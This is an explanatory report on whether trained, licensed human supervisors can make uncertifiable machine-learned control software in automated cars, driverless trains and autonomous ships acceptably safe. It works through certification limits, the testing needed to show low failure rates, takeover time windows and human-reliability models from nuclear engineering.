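# Licensed human supervisors as a safety assurance for automated vehicles, trains and ships

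## Automated vehicles, trains and ships and the people who supervise them

Automated vehicles, trains and ships use software for some or all of the steering, braking and navigating that a driver or a ship's officer would otherwise do. Some of that software learned its behaviour from data, and no existing procedure can fully certify it. Regulators therefore rely partly on drivers, control-room operators and ships' masters, who must be trained and licensed and are expected to step in when the automation fails. How much safety this adds depends a great deal on how long the person has to act, which can be about a second in a fast car and many minutes on the open sea.

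### A car, a train and a ship

From March 2024 BMW offered its 7 Series with a system called Personal Pilot L3 for an extra €6,000. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, the system worked on motorways with physically separated lanes at up to 60 km/h, and drivers could do other things while it drove. Systems of this type fall under UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping. While active, the system performs the whole driving task, including handling failures, though the driver can override it at any time. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a takeover request and any screen the driver was using for something else switches off. If the driver does nothing, the car must be able to stop by itself, according to the regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces. That stop is a minimal risk condition, the stable state that an automated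 system is meant to reach when it cannot continue.

German buyers will have little access to this arrangement for now. BMW followed Mercedes in dropping the system, leaving it out of the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series. The two makers seem to share the reasoning given in electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), that the technology is expensive and works in only a few situations. Mercedes had by then raised the top speed of its comparable Drive Pilot to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global (2026) reports that narrow conditions and regular deactivation disappointed customers. Regulation No. 157 would allow higher speeds, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) documents the amendment that raised its limit to 130 km/h. China, by contrast, approved its first two models in December 2025. According to eHangzhou's *China grants market access to first batch of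 L3 autonomous driving models* (2025), one of them drives at up to 50 km/h in a single lane, in congested traffic, on approved stretches of road in Chongqing.

The train case comes from the Pilbara, a thinly populated mining region in north-west Australia, where heavy freight trains run without drivers. Software starts each train, holds its speed and brakes it. Staff in a control centre monitor traffic and deal with faults. If they do nothing, the train runs as far as the signalling has cleared it to go, then stops. Stopping is also the normal response to a major failure on rails, on roads and at sea. In the comparison of transport modes in *Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), a report from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), only aircraft lack that option.

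The Pilbara trains have nobody in the cab to watch the track, but the emptiness of the country partly makes up for this. Orzechowski (2025), in *Autonomous inland shipping*, a study of how regulators treat unmanned operation in different industries, notes that main lines elsewhere would need either complete fencing, which nobody currently considers feasible, or much better obstacle detection. Unattended trains have therefore spread mainly on urban metros, where they date from the early 1980s.

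The best description of automated ships is the MASS Code, a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), only a limited number of crewless or remotely operated ships exist so far, though successful trials are multiplying.

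The text of the Code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) allows a ship to operate as follows. The master, who may be ashore, approves a voyage plan. An autonomous navigation system follows the route, tracks surrounding traffic, changes course or speed to avoid collisions, and alerts the master when the ship needs to deviate from the plan. A remote operator keeps watch from a remote operations centre, the place ashore from which people monitor or control the ship, and can immediately override the navigation system through controls independent of it.

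If the operator does nothing, the ship keeps sailing as long as it stays within its approved conditions. Once it leaves them, it should enter a predefined fallback state and notify the people responsible for it. A lost or degraded link to shore can trigger the same response. The Code calls for a risk assessment showing that the fallback state creates no intolerable risk, but doesn't specify what that state must be. It also calls for more than one independent fallback if the assessment shows a need for it.

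All of these planned outcomes depend on the automation detecting that something is wrong. If the car misreads the road and no internal check catches the error, the car will not request a takeover or stop automatically. The same is true of a ship that misjudges a crossing vessel while every indicator stays normal.

### The scales of automation

Each mode has its own scale of automation. For road vehicles, SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines Levels 0 to 5. China has its own taxonomy, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes as broadly parallel. For urban railways, the standard IEC 62290-1 defines grades of automation 0 to 4. For ships, IMO used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its existing conventions. The numbers do not correspond across modes, so the table's last column is the one that allows comparison.

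| Step | What the software does | What the person does | Must a person watch continuously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, Level 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives | Yes |
| Road, Level 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | Yes |
| Road, Level 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready at every moment | Yes |
| Road, Level 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Takes over on request | **No, from here on** |
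| Road, Level 4 | Drives under set conditions and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | Rides as a passenger | No |
| Road, Level 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Rides as a passenger | No |
| Rail, grade 0 | Nothing | Drives on sight | Yes |
| Rail, grade 1 | Enforces speed limits and signals | Drives | Yes |
| Rail, grade 2 | Drives from station to station | Watches the track from the cab, handles departure | Yes |
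| Rail, grade 3 | Drives, with nobody at the front | Rides as attendant, handles emergencies | **No, from here on** |
| Rail, grade 4 | Runs the train with no staff aboard | Oversees traffic from a control centre | No |
| Sea, degree 1 | Automates some tasks, supports decisions | Operates the ship from on board | Yes, apart from some automated tasks |
| Sea, degree 2 | Links the ship to shore control | Controls it from ashore, with crew aboard as backup | Yes |
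| Sea, degree 3 | Links the ship to shore control | Controls it from ashore, with no crew aboard | Yes |
| Sea, degree 4 | Decides and acts by itself | Has no continuous task under the definition | **No, on paper** |

For road vehicles, the dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver remains fully responsible and monitors the surroundings the whole time. At Level 3, iChongqing explains, limited eyes-off activity such as using a phone may be permissible, but Li (2025), in *China approves first Level 3 vehicles*, stresses that the driver must still be ready when the system prompts. Orzechowski's summary of the scale says the need for monitoring ends only at Level 4, but under the SAE definitions it ends at Level 3, and Level 4 is where the person is no longer needed.

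The supervision of trains changes at grade 3 of automation, where there is no longer a driver in the front cab. The train still carries an attendant, who can help passengers or move the train after a fault but does not watch the line ahead.

The degrees of autonomy for ships mostly describe where people are, not whether anyone has to watch. The MASS Code instead uses modes of operation. Each function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change during a voyage. The Code also keeps a human master responsible in every mode, with the means to intervene when necessary. A ship that meets the definition of degree 4 would therefore still have a human master responsible for it, and how continuously people watched it would depend on the arrangements in its approval.

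### Certification, assurance and supervision

*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a system meets a stated safety standard. Under the MASS Code, the flag state's administration (or a body it recognises) issues one certificate for the ship and one to the remote operations centre for each ship the centre operates. *Assurance* is a broader term for confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Developers can set out the grounds for that confidence in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use.

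The stated use matters because evidence gathered for one use may not hold for another. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of American workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions behind the reasoning and the faults that the designers considered. Much of that context is covered by the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the automation is meant to work. For BMW's system, these included a type of motorway and a maximum speed. (The MASS Code uses the term for single systems and calls the capabilities and limits of the whole ship its operational envelope.) The context also includes the people. In an example from the Code, a centre's operators have approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship, the administration may have to review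 the assumptions behind the approval, even though the first ship has not changed.

The IET report describes several standards for what counts as "acceptably safe". In British practice, operators are expected to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A railway rule known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new guided transport system to be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. Under another European rule, a technical system may add to a person's risk of death by at most one twentieth of the lowest natural mortality rate in the population. Germany uses the rate for children aged five to 15, which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, so the limit is 10⁻⁵, or one death a year among 100,000 people. Like GAMAB, the MASS Code sets its standard by comparison, calling for the level of safety that people expect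 of a conventional ship.

A *supervisor* is any person, on board or remote, whose safety role is to monitor, advise or take over from an automated system. Supervisors include the BMW driver, the ship's remote operator and the safety driver, a trained person who watches the automation in a test vehicle. Remote supervisors may provide *remote assistance*, where they give advice or permission while the automation keeps control, or *remote driving*, where they directly control steering, braking or propulsion.

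A *takeover request* is a signal from the automation for a person to resume control; Regulation No. 157 calls it a transition demand. *Takeover time* is the time from that signal, or from when the hazard becomes visible, to the person's first control action. The *intervention window* is the time from when a supervisor could first know of a problem to the last moment they can act to prevent harm.

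The window in which a driver can intervene shrinks as speed rises. Suppose a stationary obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 m/s². At 60 km/h the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so an attentive driver has 60 metres, or 3.6 seconds, before braking must begin. At 95 km/h the car needs about 50 metres to stop, which leaves 1.1 seconds. If the driver is reading, as Level 3 can allow, the window in practice starts only when the car issues a takeover request, which it may not do.

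### The argument for relying on a supervisor

The case for putting a licensed person behind uncertified software has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can show that the software, on its own, is safe enough.
2. A competent person can correct the software's failures.
3. A licence and training show that a person is competent.
4. When a failure comes, the person has time to act.
5. Therefore the software and the person together are acceptably safe.

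The MASS Code is based on the understanding that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW), plus additional training in remote operations. They should also have "ample time" to grasp the situation and assume control, but the Code does not specify how long that is. Regulation No. 157 relies less on the driver, since the car must be able to stop without one, and an unattended metro relies even less on a human.

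The argument is qualitative, but its conclusion is about an amount of risk. The two are linked by the *miss probability*, the chance that a needed intervention is absent, too late or wrong. If the software needs an intervention once in 10,000 hours and supervisors miss one in ten, harm follows once in 100,000 hours. A regulator needs some estimate of both figures to reach the conclusion, but the argument's first premise is that the software's failure rate is hard to establish.

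## Why learned control software cannot be fully certified

Regulators rarely know the failure rate of safety software when they approve it. They mainly assess how the developer built it, on the theory that a disciplined process leaves few dangerous mistakes. Machine-learned software fits badly into that process. A developer could try to measure the failure rate directly, but for the strictest targets the testing would take impractically long.

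### How conventional software gets approved

The process starts with an analysis of hazards. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how aviation engineers ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, then rank the effects from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The rank sets a development assurance level from E up to A. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a higher level requires more checks. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. The rail software standard EN 50128 and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, use a similar scale, and ISO 26262 has its own for cars.

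Engineers then write requirements and trace each one into the code. Suppose a train's software must brake when the train exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h. An engineer can point to the lines that compare the train's speed with the limit, and to tests at 4, 5 and 6 km/h over it. If some code serves no requirement, the developer has to explain it or remove it. Coverage testing measures how much of the program the tests run. At level A, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

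Rail and road differ in who checks all this. A railway system needs an independent safety assessment before approval. For cars, the vehicle model needs type approval, but its components are not certified separately, and manufacturers follow ISO 26262 voluntarily.

Each integrity level has target failure rates. At SIL 4, a function that acts only occasionally should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, and a function in continuous use should fail between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times per hour. But *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that these targets apply only to random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. Software faults are design mistakes, present from the start, and the standards address them by listing recommended practices for each level. "SIL 4 software" therefore means software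 built using the practices recommended for SIL 4.

Even for conventional code, it is an open question how reliable certification makes the software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what they can claim for a system built to a given safety integrity level. But conventional certification does at least let a reviewer trace each hazard to a requirement, some code and a test.

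### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The main requirement for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images might be to detect every pedestrian within 80 metres. Delseny and colleagues use the word *specifiability* for how correctly and completely a list of requirements can describe a system. Nobody has a correct and complete list for "pedestrian". It would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man lying in the road, and exclude the cardboard figure outside a shop. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, discuss this problem as a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what the specification states. The gap widens as decisions pass from people to software, because human drivers understand context that nobody had to write down.

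Developers supply examples in place of the missing definition. They collect images, label the pedestrians, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs mostly match the labels. This breaks traceability, because an engineer can't point to the parameters that implement "detect a person lying down" as she could point to the speed comparison in the train. Much of what she would want to review is in the data, but Delseny and colleagues note that DO-178C, ISO 26262 and EN 50128 do not address data collection, labelling or training.

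The trained network may not compute the function the developer wanted, for three reasons. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent that function. The training images are only a sample of what the car will encounter. The training procedure may also produce a worse network than the images would have allowed. Reviewing the code line by line would not reveal any of these problems.

Coverage testing doesn't help much either. A typical network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a single picture can exercise nearly all of its code. A tester could therefore report full coverage without testing any images of pedestrians at night.

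It is also hard to generalise from a test that the system has passed. If a bridge has carried 40 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will carry 39. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that even ordinary software does not support this kind of inference, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from a stress that a designer could overbuild against. Neural networks have the same weakness. Researchers have made them misclassify images by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about a very similar one.

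Adler and Klaes estimate that networks for common classification tasks misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. The SIL 4 limit is one failure in 10,000 demands. The comparison is rough because a car that misreads one frame may still detect a pedestrian from other frames, or from radar or lidar if it has them.

But multiplying the per-frame miss probabilities overstates how much the extra frames help. If the network misses a person in dark clothing in one frame, it is likely to miss the same person in the next. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in conventional software. Programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them helps much less than it would if they failed independently.

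Rail has taken the most cautious approach. Delseny and colleagues report that the rail software standard EN 50128 does not recommend artificial intelligence above SIL 0, the lowest safety integrity level. Driverless metros can meet the standards because their train control contains no machine learning.

### How much testing would be enough

A developer could leave the inside of the software alone, run the finished system and count the failures. Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then e^(−λt). If λ is high enough to push this probability below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so a developer who has a clean record can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

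λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

The required time therefore grows in proportion as the target rate shrinks.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (US road deaths, at 25 mph) | 11 million | 15 months |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (upper limit for SIL 4) | 300 million | 34 years |
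| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for one failure would be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

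Butler and Finelli also checked whether the history of debugging could reduce the testing time needed. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. They fitted such a curve to data from six experimental programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be removed before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate. The results ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, because frequent bugs are found early and the remaining ones hardly ever appear. The exception is a slow system that engineers can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. This exception doesn't apply to a perception system, which handles many images a second.

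Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for *t* hours without failure, they should give even odds that it will run for another *t* without failing. To believe after 1,000 failure-free hours that the program's median life is a million hours, the observer would essentially have to believe it beforehand.

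A more modest target for automated cars is to match human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the formula above, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and would take the same fleet 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that automated cars do no worse on injuries.

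All these calculations hold only while the software stays the same, but developers change it to fix faults. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper bound on the harm a bad fix can do. To be confident that the repaired program is as reliable as the old one, the developer has to run it for a long time again. An engineer can see which lines changed in conventional code, but retraining a network can alter every parameter, including those that helped it handle pedestrians correctly.

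The American robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. If such a fleet received new software every month, each version would accumulate about 17 million miles. A month without a death would then show only that the fatality rate was below roughly 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human figure. Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence about the new one if the two are closely similar. How much is a matter of judgement, because there is no accepted measure of similarity between two pieces of software. When a fleet moves to a new city, the weight to give its earlier miles is also a matter of judgement.

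### What developers offer instead

The main substitute is the safety case. Adler and Klaes explain that a conventional standard leaves implicit the argument for why its prescribed steps together make a system safe. That argument rests on assumptions experts made when they wrote the standard, such as that safety functions are fairly simple. A safety case states the argument for a particular system so that an assessor can challenge it. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine. The argument assumes that the camera can detect body heat through clothing, and writing this down may lead the operator to restrict what workers wear.

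For road vehicles, part of the argument comes from ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when low sun blinds a camera. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, developers classify scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios, then change the design or restrict the operating conditions to address the ones they find.

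An annex to an early version of the standard applies this to automatic emergency braking. Engineers use field data to find the rate of rear-end collisions without the system, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of data they need. However, Burton and McDermid find that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for deciding when few enough unknown scenarios remain. They believe some will inevitably remain in a complex system.

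Newer documents fill other gaps. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024 that is a step short of a full international standard, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. EASA, the EU aviation regulator, issued concept papers on machine learning before opening a consultation on formal guidance in late 2025. UNECE, the UN body behind Regulation No. 157, has drafted a global regulation for automated driving that relies on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. These documents should make the evidence better organised and easier to challenge, but they don't reduce the amount of testing needed to show statistically that failures are rare.

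Designers can also keep the learned component from having the last word, by placing a simpler, certifiable monitor between it and the brakes.

### Is "not certifiable" only a statement about today's standards?

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Regulations can change, and some researchers would even license the machine itself, much as a state licenses a driver.

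European rail law already has a procedure for novel technology. A manufacturer lists where its "innovative solution" departs from the existing specifications, and if the European Commission approves it, new specifications and a new evaluation method follow. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

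However, a new standard could allow learned software to be certified even if its failure rate were no better known than it is now. Conventional software has been certified on roughly that basis for decades. A regulator who wants to know how much work is left for the supervisor would learn more from new evidence about the failure rate than from a change in the rules.

The evidence for cars has changed considerably since Kalra and Paddock wrote. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and sorts crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the study's main results as 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*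 (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars produced 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population as a whole. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

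Waymo's own later figures cover more serious crashes. Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles to March 2026, and EVwire (2026) gives the difference as 45 crashes. Together these imply about three such crashes for Waymo and about 48 for human drivers. Waymo's count could easily have been one or six by chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

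Even without a single death, 220 million miles would be too few to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the average driver's. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 2.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 9% chance of completing it without any. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

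Splitting the record by city makes the numbers smaller still. Waymo reports that its cars had no serious or fatal crash in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. That sounds impressive, but drivers at the human rate would also have had none about 30% of the time. (Waymo claims statistical significance in Atlanta for the more common injury and airbag crashes, which is reasonable.)

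The figures also come from mapped urban roads, as analysts cited by Quartz note, and are weak evidence about another company's software or driving on a motorway at 130 km/h. Because the service includes remote staff, the figures don't isolate the software's failure rate. Too few ships sail without a crew for anyone to estimate the rates of even common kinds of accident with similar confidence.

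## How the time available sets the chance of a successful intervention

Developers can estimate how often a supervisor would catch a failure even when they do not know how often the software fails. They start with the time available, because the whole sequence from the first sign of a problem to the vehicle's response must fit within the intervention window. The supervisor must also take the right action.

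### What has to fit inside the window

Suppose an operator in a control room supervises a driverless shuttle bus, and a van is blocking its lane. Seven things take up time:

1. The software works out that it has a problem and raises an alarm.
2. The alarm and the camera pictures travel to the control room.
3. The operator looks up from another task.
4. She works out what is in the road and what else is moving nearby.
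5. She decides whether to stop the bus or steer it around the van.
6. She presses the brake.
7. The command travels back to the bus and the brakes take hold.

A driver on board has no communication delay, and a safety driver who is already watching the road may not need the alarm. A remote operator performs only steps 3 to 6, so she has only the time that the other steps leave. If the window is 7 seconds and the alarm, network and brakes take 2, she has 5. Software that waits to confirm a problem before alerting her raises fewer false alarms, but each second it waits gives her one second less to respond.

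Nuclear engineers divide the time in much the same way. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes when the plant needs protection, when the operators learn of it, and the last moment at which a safety system can start and still work. Designers get the time available from engineering models of the fault, and the time people need from task analysis, simulation or observation. ONR also considers it good practice to check for "cliff edge" effects, where a small extra delay turns success into failure.

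### A worked example

People vary in how quickly they respond, so the operator's share of the time is a distribution. Suppose that response times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most responses are then fairly quick, with a long tail of slow ones. With a median of 3 seconds and a spread, σ (sigma), of 0.5, about two-thirds of responses take between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds. Suppose also that 2% of people do not respond at all, because they are asleep, are ill or did not hear the alarm. These figures are illustrative, since real takeover times depend on the warning and on what the person was doing.

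If the person has *t* seconds, the miss probability is:

miss(t) = 0.02 + 0.98 × [1 − Φ(ln(t/3) / 0.5)]

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For 5 seconds, ln(5/3) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.02. About 15% of a bell curve lies above 1.02, so about 15% of the people who respond do so too late. Including those who never respond, 17% fail to respond in time.

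The last column of the table assumes that the software needs an intervention once in 10,000 hours.

| Time for the person | Miss probability | Average time between harmful failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 51% | 20,000 hours |
| 5 seconds | 17% | 59,000 hours |
| 7 seconds | 6.4% | 160,000 hours |
| 10 seconds | 2.8% | 360,000 hours |
| 20 seconds | 2.0% | 500,000 hours |

If a design gives people exactly the median time they need to intervene, about half of interventions fail. Extending the window from 5 to 10 seconds cuts failures by a factor of six, but extending it to 20 seconds cuts the remaining failures by less than a third. The failure rate never falls below 2%, however long the window is.

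The result also depends heavily on σ. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, timed control-room crews from six nuclear plants in simulators and collected more than 1,000 data points. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) lists average values of σ between 0.38 and 0.77, depending on reactor type and the kind of cue. With a σ of 0.38, fewer than 0.1% of responders in the example would take longer than 10 seconds. With a σ of 0.77, about 6% would, although the median is 3 seconds in both cases. Average takeover times alone therefore give little indication of how safe a 10-second window is.

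### Why more time stops helping

EPRI's curve has no lower limit like the 2% in the example. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, points out in a review of human reliability methods that users of the curve in effect assume a crew will reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time. EPRI's team developed a second method partly to set such a limit. It covers eight ways a crew can go wrong, such as overlooking a reading or skipping a step in a procedure.

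One of the eight is misleading information. In the decision tree that Boring and Gertman reproduce, the crew's probability of failure is 0.003 if the written procedure warns about the discrepancy. Without a warning, it is 0.01 for crews who have practised that situation in a simulator, 0.1 for crews with only relevant general training, and 1 for crews with neither. At Three Mile Island in 1979, an indicator light did not show that a relief valve was stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut off water that the reactor needed.

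In this method, extra time helps mainly because someone else may notice the mistake, such as another crew member, a technical adviser or the next shift. The same applies when a supervisor never responds. Suppose 20 seconds are available and the system alerts a second person if the first has done nothing after 10. If the second person has the same response times and their chances of responding in time are independent, both will miss about one failure in 1,800, compared with one in 50 for one person.

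Independence is a generous assumption. Two operators may sit in the same room, look at the same misleading picture and remember the same run of false alarms. SPAR-H, a simplified method that NRC uses, adjusts for this by raising the second person's miss probability, P:

- (1 + 19P) / 20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6P) / 7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + P) / 2 for high dependence

In the example, the second person's probability of missing then rises from 2.8% to 7.6%, 17% or 51%, depending on the level of dependence. With high dependence (51%), adding a second person only about halves the number of misses.

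It also matters whether the 2% comes from a few people or from everyone. If one person in 50 never responds to alarms, a practical test could identify those people and a regulator could refuse them a licence. If everyone is inattentive 2% of the time, they could all pass the test and the 2% floor would remain. The remedies would then be shorter shifts, monitoring of the driver's attention, or a machine that can operate safely without the driver's help.

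Wrong actions also raise the minimum miss probability. If 1% of supervisors who respond in time do the wrong thing, such as braking when only steering would avoid a collision, the miss probability at 20 seconds rises from 2% to about 3%.

### Multiplying by a failure rate that nobody knows

If supervisors have 20 seconds to intervene and each vehicle has one harmful failure in 500,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running non-stop would have one every three weeks. If supervisors had only 5 seconds, the fleet would have one every two and a half days.

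These figures depend on the assumed rate of one needed intervention per 10,000 hours. If engineers know only that the rate lies between one in 1,000 hours and one in 100,000, then with a 20-second window, harm could occur anywhere from once in 50,000 hours to once in 5 million. The supervisor divides the risk by 50 across that whole range, but a regulator can't judge from this reduction alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

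The factor of 50 could still save a great deal of testing. Without supervisors, the 1,000 vehicles would have to run for 34 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that harm occurs no more than once in 100 million hours. With supervisors who miss 2% of failures, the software could fail as often as once in 2 million hours and still meet that limit. Showing this with the same confidence would take 6 million failure-free hours, which the fleet could complete in about eight months.

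The developer would then have to show that the 2% figure is right. About 150 tests in a row without a miss would support it at the same confidence level, which is far less work than testing the software. But the tests would have to resemble real failures, because people who know a test is coming are likely to respond more quickly and reliably than people who have seen nothing go wrong for months.

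### When software and supervisor fail together

The calculation so far multiplies an average failure rate by an average miss probability, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. Fog can hide a van from the camera and from the driver. If λ is the software's failure rate and *m* the miss probability, the rate of harm is:

average of (λ × m) = (average λ) × (average m) + covariance of λ and m

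The covariance is positive when λ and *m* tend to be high together. Engineers call a shared source of failure, such as fog, a *common cause*.

Suppose that 5% of driving hours are foggy and that fog makes the software ten times as likely to need help. If the software needs help once per 10,000 hours overall, it needs help 0.69 times per 10,000 hours in clear weather and 6.9 times in fog. Drivers see the hazard later in fog, so they have 5 seconds instead of 10, and their miss probability is 17% instead of 2.8%.

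Multiplying the overall averages gives one harmful failure in 286,000 hours. Calculating clear and foggy hours separately gives one in 130,000 hours, more than twice the rate. Fog accounts for a twentieth of the driving but about three-quarters of the harmful failures. A developer who had tested drivers only in clear weather would have expected one harmful failure in 360,000 hours.

Keeping the vehicle out of fog would prevent most of this harm, if the system recognises fog early enough. Darkness, spray and low sun can have the same effect as fog, as can a power failure that disables the automation and the link to a remote operator at the same time.

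A missing alarm is a common cause too. Suppose that in one failure in ten the software doesn't detect the hazard and so gives no alarm, and that a driver who is reading misses all of those failures. The minimum chance of a missed intervention then rises from 2% to about 12%.

The covariance could also be negative. A driver may easily recognise a child in an unusual costume that a neural network misses, and the software may detect a car in a blind spot that the driver overlooks. In such cases the simple product overstates the risk. Developers would have to study failures in the relevant conditions to find out which effect is larger, and they may have few to study.

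### The nuclear diagnosis curve

The best-known attempt to quantify how the time available affects diagnosis is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in final form in 1983. Analysts usually quote its nominal curve for a single abnormal event as follows.

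| Time since the alarm | Chance that the control-room crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.00001 |

These are medians with wide uncertainty bounds. For 30 minutes, the bounds are usually a factor of ten either way, so the chance could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. Analysts separately add the probabilities of error in carrying out the response.

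The powers of ten came from expert judgement rather than counts of failures. According to NRC's review, a few of the handbook's error probabilities have some basis in empirical evidence, and the rest are the judgement of its authors, who drew on decades of research and practice in industrial and military facilities. An October 1980 draft, which NRC published, claimed only that the probabilities should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment and procedures, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

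Later methods still depend on expert judgment. NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, includes a model for uncertainty about time, but a panel of experts estimated the method's error probabilities. For a related version, NRC-funded researchers asked experts how to determine the probability that a task takes longer than the time available, which the worked example calculates.

Boring and Gertman warn their students about applying such figures to other tasks. In THERP, the error rate for routine repetitive tasks is between 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per operation. A concert pianist hits 3,996 keys in the first movement of Mozart's K. 453, so at those rates each performance would average between 12 and 40 wrong notes.

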